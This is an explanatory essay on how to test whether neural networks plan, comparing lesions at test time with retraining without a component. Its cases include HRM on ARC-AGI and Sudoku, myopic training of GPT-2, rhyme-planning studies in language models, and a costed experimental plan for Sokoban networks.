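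ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes its experiments in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers varied the maximum number of loops in training and the number at test time, so each combination of the two is a possible experiment.

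| | Tested with 1 loop | Tested with 4 or 8 loops | Tested with 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 1 loop | Baseline, with no refinement at either stage | Not compared | Not compared |
| Trained with up to 4 or 8 loops | Not compared | Matched training and testing (8 loops double the baseline score) | Not compared |
| Trained with up to 16 loops | More than 15 points above the baseline | Smaller further gains | Full model |

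Write P(m, n) for the score of a model trained with up to m loops and tested with n. Then

lesion cost = P(16, 16) − P(16, 1)

retraining cost = P(16, 16) − P(1, 1).

Training without the loops lowers the score by P(16, 1) − P(1, 1) more than removing them at test time does, a difference of more than 15 points. If the full model scores about 40% and the baseline about half that, training without the loops lowers the score by roughly 20 points and removing them at test time lowers it by under 5. Tian found the reverse pattern. A researcher who only removed the loops at test time would conclude that they hardly matter, even though a model trained without them does far worse.

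Recurrence therefore seems to matter here mainly for how it changes the weights during training. Each loop starts where the previous one stopped, so the model is trained to improve many different partial answers. Eventually it can make most of the improvement in one loop.

The benefit might instead come from extra corrections to the weights, not from the recurrence. HRM calculates a separate error after each loop and uses it to adjust the weights, so a model trained with 16 loops gets up to 16 corrections every time it sees a puzzle, while a model trained with one loop gets one. An experimenter could test this by training the one-loop model for up to 16 times as long, until both models have had the same number of corrections.

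The way HRM handles ARC-AGI also leaves less for its loops to do at test time. The model receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example grids, so it must already have learned the rule that goes with that code. When ARC Prize trained it on examples from only the 400 evaluation puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% in the original study, which used 960 puzzles. The model apparently finds rules mostly during training. A Sokoban network can't learn the solution to an unseen board in advance, so its recurrence may matter more at test time.

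Retraining also corrected the original explanation of why HRM works. Its designers attributed its performance to two modules, one slow and one fast, loosely modelled on the brain. ARC Prize replaced both with an ordinary transformer of the same size but kept the loops, and the score came within about five points of HRM's, even though the transformer used less computation.

### Refining an answer or guessing again

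Results on another puzzle, Sudoku, seem to contradict the claim that loops matter mainly in training. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tested HRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The standard version always runs the maximum number of loops at test time, although it learns a signal for when to stop. When the researchers used that signal to stop the loops, the model's score rose from 55% to above 90%. They describe this as the opposite of ARC Prize's conclusion.

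But the two experiments changed different things. ARC Prize limited every puzzle to the same number of loops, while Ge and colleagues let the model stop at a different point on each one. Their model did better with fewer loops on average, so the result doesn't show that long computation at test time is valuable. They think the extra loops were turning correct answers into wrong ones.

Ren and Liu (2026) studied HRM on the same set of puzzles in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, and their results are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Once their model had a correct answer to one of these hard puzzles, later loops did not change it. Stopping early can help only if the right answer appears at some loop and then disappears, so it would have solved almost no additional puzzles in their model. Recording the answer after every loop in both versions would show where the difference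 comes from.

Ren and Liu also found that HRM's error on an individual puzzle usually drops a little, stays flat for many loops, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never gets there. Often the internal state settles at a point that corresponds to a wrong answer and stays there. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each loop, which makes it look as if the model were steadily refining its solution. Ren and Liu conclude that the loops work more like repeated guesses than like steps of reasoning.

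Repeated guessing would produce a smooth average. Suppose each loop has an independent 5% chance of finding the solution, after which the model keeps it. The share of puzzles solved after n loops is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% after one loop, 19% after four, 34% after eight and 56% after sixteen. The curve rises steadily even though the model makes no partial progress on any puzzle before solving it.

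The model also had trouble with nearly complete puzzles. It sometimes failed with a single empty square, and it kept the right answer in only about 75% of very easy puzzles. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles fixed this and raised the score on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then gave the model more guesses by running it on altered versions of each puzzle and by combining models from different points in training. Together these changes raised the score to 96.9%.

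In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) read the model's behaviour differently. They conclude that the model is refining its answer, because rule violations gradually disappear from its intermediate Sudoku grids. The error curves for single puzzles seem to be better evidence than a few example grids, but they measure only the model's output. Its internal state could be making progress that doesn't yet show in the answer. Probes might reveal this, although *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, another mechanistic study, concludes that standard interpretability tools fail on this model.

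An experimenter can test whether a network that improves with extra computation is guessing or planning by comparing one long run with several short runs from slightly different starting states. Both conditions use the same total number of loops, and a level counts as solved if any run solves it. A network that guesses should do about as well with the short runs, while one that extends a plan step by step should do worse because each restart throws away its progress. The evidence for step-by-step planning is already stronger for the DRC than for HRM, since probes show the DRC's plans growing from tick to tick.

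### Training a language model without a reason to prepare

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer stores activations for every token it has processed, and its attention heads read them when it processes later tokens. These activations are its carried state. They might contain plans for later words, or only information about the text so far.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested this by changing what training rewards. In ordinary training, the error at a late token adjusts the weights in two ways. It changes how the model processes that token, and it also changes how the model processed earlier tokens, so that they store something more useful. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at token i, and ℓⱼ for the error at token j. The full adjustment follows the sum

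Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all j ≥ i.

The terms with j > i reward the model for preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues dropped them and kept only those with j = i, a method they call myopic training. This leaves the model able to read everything it stored earlier, but removes the incentive to store anything that doesn't help with the current token.

They first checked the method on an artificial task where preparation is essential. The model receives a series of numbers and must either repeat the current number x or add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A small model can do this if it computes sin(10x) as each number arrives and stores the result, even though it has no immediate use for it. In one version of the task, normal training brought the error down to 0.003. Myopic training left it at 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Probes confirmed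 that the normally trained model stored the sines.

The difference was small on ordinary text. The table shows results for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that the researchers trained from scratch in each condition. A lower error means the model gave the actual next token a higher probability.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic, with memory but no incentive to prepare | 3.40 |
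| No access to stored activations | 5.33 |

Training without memory raised the error by 2.05, while training without the incentive to prepare raised it by only 0.12, about 6% as much. Nearly all the benefit of memory therefore came from information that the model computes even without the incentive to prepare. Wu and colleagues compare such information to a trail of breadcrumbs because it is useful later, even though the model did not compute it for that purpose.

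They also found that myopic training reduced performance more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained these larger models starting from published weights from normal training, not from scratch. Some of the old preparation may have survived, which would make the reduction look too small. The switch may also have disrupted models that relied on preparation, which would make the reduction look too large. The trend with size therefore isn't a clean measure of what models learn without the incentive to prepare.

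### Suppressing a planned rhyme

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on a trained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. To check, they used an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activations into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

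When the researchers suppressed those features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also added features for unrelated words such as "green", and in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

This lesion removes one possible plan and leaves the rest of the memory intact, so the model goes on writing sensible verse. The changes earlier in the line are the strongest evidence of planning, because a model that picked a rhyme only on reaching the last word would not be expected to change the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the evidence comes from a small number of examples from one model that outsiders can't examine.

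### Why the two results don't conflict

The two experiments differ in more than their method, which may explain why the GPT-2 result might suggest that language models don't plan, and the rhyming result that they do. GPT-2 is a small, early model, and myopic training seems to hurt larger models more. The myopic experiment also averages over ordinary text, most of which doesn't require looking ahead. If planning a rhyme reduced the error by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average would improve by only 0.002, far too little to notice.

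A subtler reason is that a model may learn to plan without any incentive to prepare. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who plan their rhymes. A model that guesses how a line of verse will end can better predict the next word, such as "like" in a line that will end with "rabbit", so even myopic training rewards the guess. The stored guess could then influence the rest of the line, and suppressing it would change the rhyme. So even if myopic training worsens a model's predictions only slightly, the model may still form plans that control what it writes. To test this, researchers could train a large model myopically, have it write couplets, and suppress its stored guesses about the rhymes.

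Conversely, suppressing a planned rhyme shows that the trained model uses it, but not that training built it for later use or that a model without it would write worse poetry.

### Newer work on rhymes

Later studies of open models reached different conclusions about how common planning is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line about as reliably as the models normally rhymed.

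They also checked whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the line it would have rhymed with was gone. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal in the models they tested.

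Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a similar standard but reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it to fit. The largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, met this standard on short phrases. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" in advance and so chose "an" over "a". In couplets, the researchers could change the rhyme, but the new line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old line did. They found signs of planning within short phrases such as "in the night", but little across a whole line.

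The two groups tested the lead-up to the rhyme differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, so the surrounding words may have had little further effect. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, so their test may detect weaker effects.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, raise a more basic problem. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the other models. Those models continued to attend to the last word of the first line, and replacing the activations there did change the rhyme.

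So most of these models seem to store an observation, the word they have to rhyme with, rather than a rhyme they have chosen. Erasing that word from memory would ruin the couplet whether or not the model plans. Some of the success in changing rhymes may also come from altering the model's memory of the first line. The changes to the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning, but the studies disagree about them.

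Hanna and Ameisen suggest why language models might plan so little. During the main stage of training, the model always continues from text that somebody else wrote. If it fails to prepare for a word, the correct text appears anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect its later input. A network that learns by trial and error, such as a DRC, has to continue from the results of its own moves, even after it pushes a box into a corner. It may therefore face more pressure to plan, and results from language models may not apply to it.

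### Removing the component partway through training

An experimenter can also remove a component partway through training and then continue training, which shows when the component matters. If a network needs memory only early in training, early removal should do more harm than late removal.

Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, combined all three kinds of removal in one study. Its networks sort patterns of simulated nerve impulses into two classes. They have 2,000 recurrently connected units and 40 others that provide a shortcut from input to output. Keskin removed the shortcut, so the results don't concern recurrence or planning, but the design would work for either.

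| When the shortcut is removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35 of 50 networks learned the task, compared with 49 of 50 that had the shortcut |
| After 5 of 50 rounds of training | 2 of 13 failed |
| After 10 rounds | 1 of 12 failed |
| After 25 rounds | 1 of 12 failed |
| After training | 16 of 20 were unaffected, and one fell from 98.9% to 62.0% accuracy |

The networks that learned without the shortcut ended up about as accurate as those that had it. The shortcut mostly made learning more reliable. One network learned the task when it never had the shortcut, but failed when it lost the shortcut after five rounds. Keskin suggests that the other units had come to depend on the shortcut by then.

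Too few networks lost the shortcut midway through training to establish a pattern. In the same experiment, none of the 13 networks that lost it at the very start failed. If the true failure rate were 30%, as in the larger experiment, this would happen only about 1% of the time (0.7¹³), so the two experiments don't agree well. Keskin also counted a network as successful if its accuracy reached 80% at any point in training, so a network that learned the task and then collapsed when it lost the shortcut would still count as a success. Using the score at the end of training would avoid this problem. Keskin acknowledges that the study also lacks a control in which plain connections from input to output replace the special units.

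In Sokoban, an experimenter could save copies of a DRC at several points in training. From each copy, one network would continue training as before and another would train with its state reset at every move. Both would start from the same weights, so starting weights couldn't explain any difference between them. Probes at the end would show whether the reset network now formed its plan in a single pass or had replaced planning with habits.

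### Brief retraining after a lesion

Recovery training is a compromise between the two experiments that takes less compute than training a new network without the component. The experimenter disables the component in a fully trained network, then briefly trains all the remaining weights with it still disabled. Suppose a network's score falls from 90% to 30% when it loses its memory, then climbs back to 80% after 2% of the original training time. Its weights must already have contained most of what it needed to play without memory. Removing the memory probably disrupted how the network's parts work together more than it destroyed the skill.

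Two comparisons make this result easier to interpret. Training a new network without memory for the same short time shows how much such a network can learn from scratch in that time. Giving an intact network the same extra training shows whether the original could still improve. Testing the recovered network on long corridor levels also helps, since quick recovery on ordinary levels may only mean that it has learned new heuristics.

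Recovery training can't replace training without memory from the start. The network may keep a way of playing that a memoryless network would never have learned, or it may fail to move away from one that no longer suits it.

Research outside planning had already shown that retraining can change a conclusion. As Tian recounts, Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested methods meant to identify which parts of an input matter to a network. When they removed those parts and retrained the network, the ranking of the methods changed. Liu and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which shrinks a trained network by cutting out parts and then training it a little more. They found that the same small networks could do just as well when trained from scratch, so the weights inherited from the large network weren't always worth keeping.

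### An order of work and what it costs

It makes sense to begin with the experiments that use existing networks, because they take the least compute. The compute estimates below are in full training runs, since running a trained network on a few thousand levels takes very little compute by comparison.

| Step | What it can establish | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe the trained networks for a plan and edit it | Whether a plan controls their moves | None beyond the original networks |
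| 2. Lesion the component, with several replacement values and control lesions | Whether the networks depend on it, and whether the plan disappears with it | None |
| 3. Give the lesioned networks recovery training | How easily their weights adapt to the loss | About 2–5% of a run for each network |
| 4. Train networks without the component from the start | Whether this kind of network needs it to do the task | At least five runs for each design |
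| 5. Probe and edit the new networks, and test them on changed levels | Whether they plan in their layers or use habits | None |
| 6. Remove the component partway through training | When the component matters | Part of a run for each copy |

Ideally, experimenters choose the test levels and scoring before the first lesion, so that the results can't influence the choice. They should also lesion every full network they have trained. In Keskin's study, a researcher who tested only one network would have had an 80% chance of seeing no effect and a 5% chance of seeing a collapse.

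In Sokoban, at 2 billion game steps per run, training five DRCs, five DRCs with their state reset throughout training, and five ResNets takes 30 billion steps. Recovery training for five networks, at 2% of a run each, adds 0.2 billion. Removing memory from copies of one network after 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of training, and training each copy to the end, takes 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.4 runs, or 4.8 billion steps. Shortening every run would save the most compute, but it would also exaggerate the disadvantage of networks that learn slowly. Using a smaller task is a safer way to save compute, and Tian trained 729 networks on a single consumer graphics card.

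How many steps to run depends on the claim. The first two are enough to test whether one particular network plans, provided that editing the plan changes the network's moves. Showing that planning requires memory means continuing to step 5. A small drop in performance after removing recurrence or memory from a trained network is no reason to stop early, because HRM's loops also seemed unimportant until researchers trained the model without them. If removal after training hurts performance much more than training without the component, the next experiment to run is one like Tian's control, which blocks the most likely substitute and repeats both measurements.
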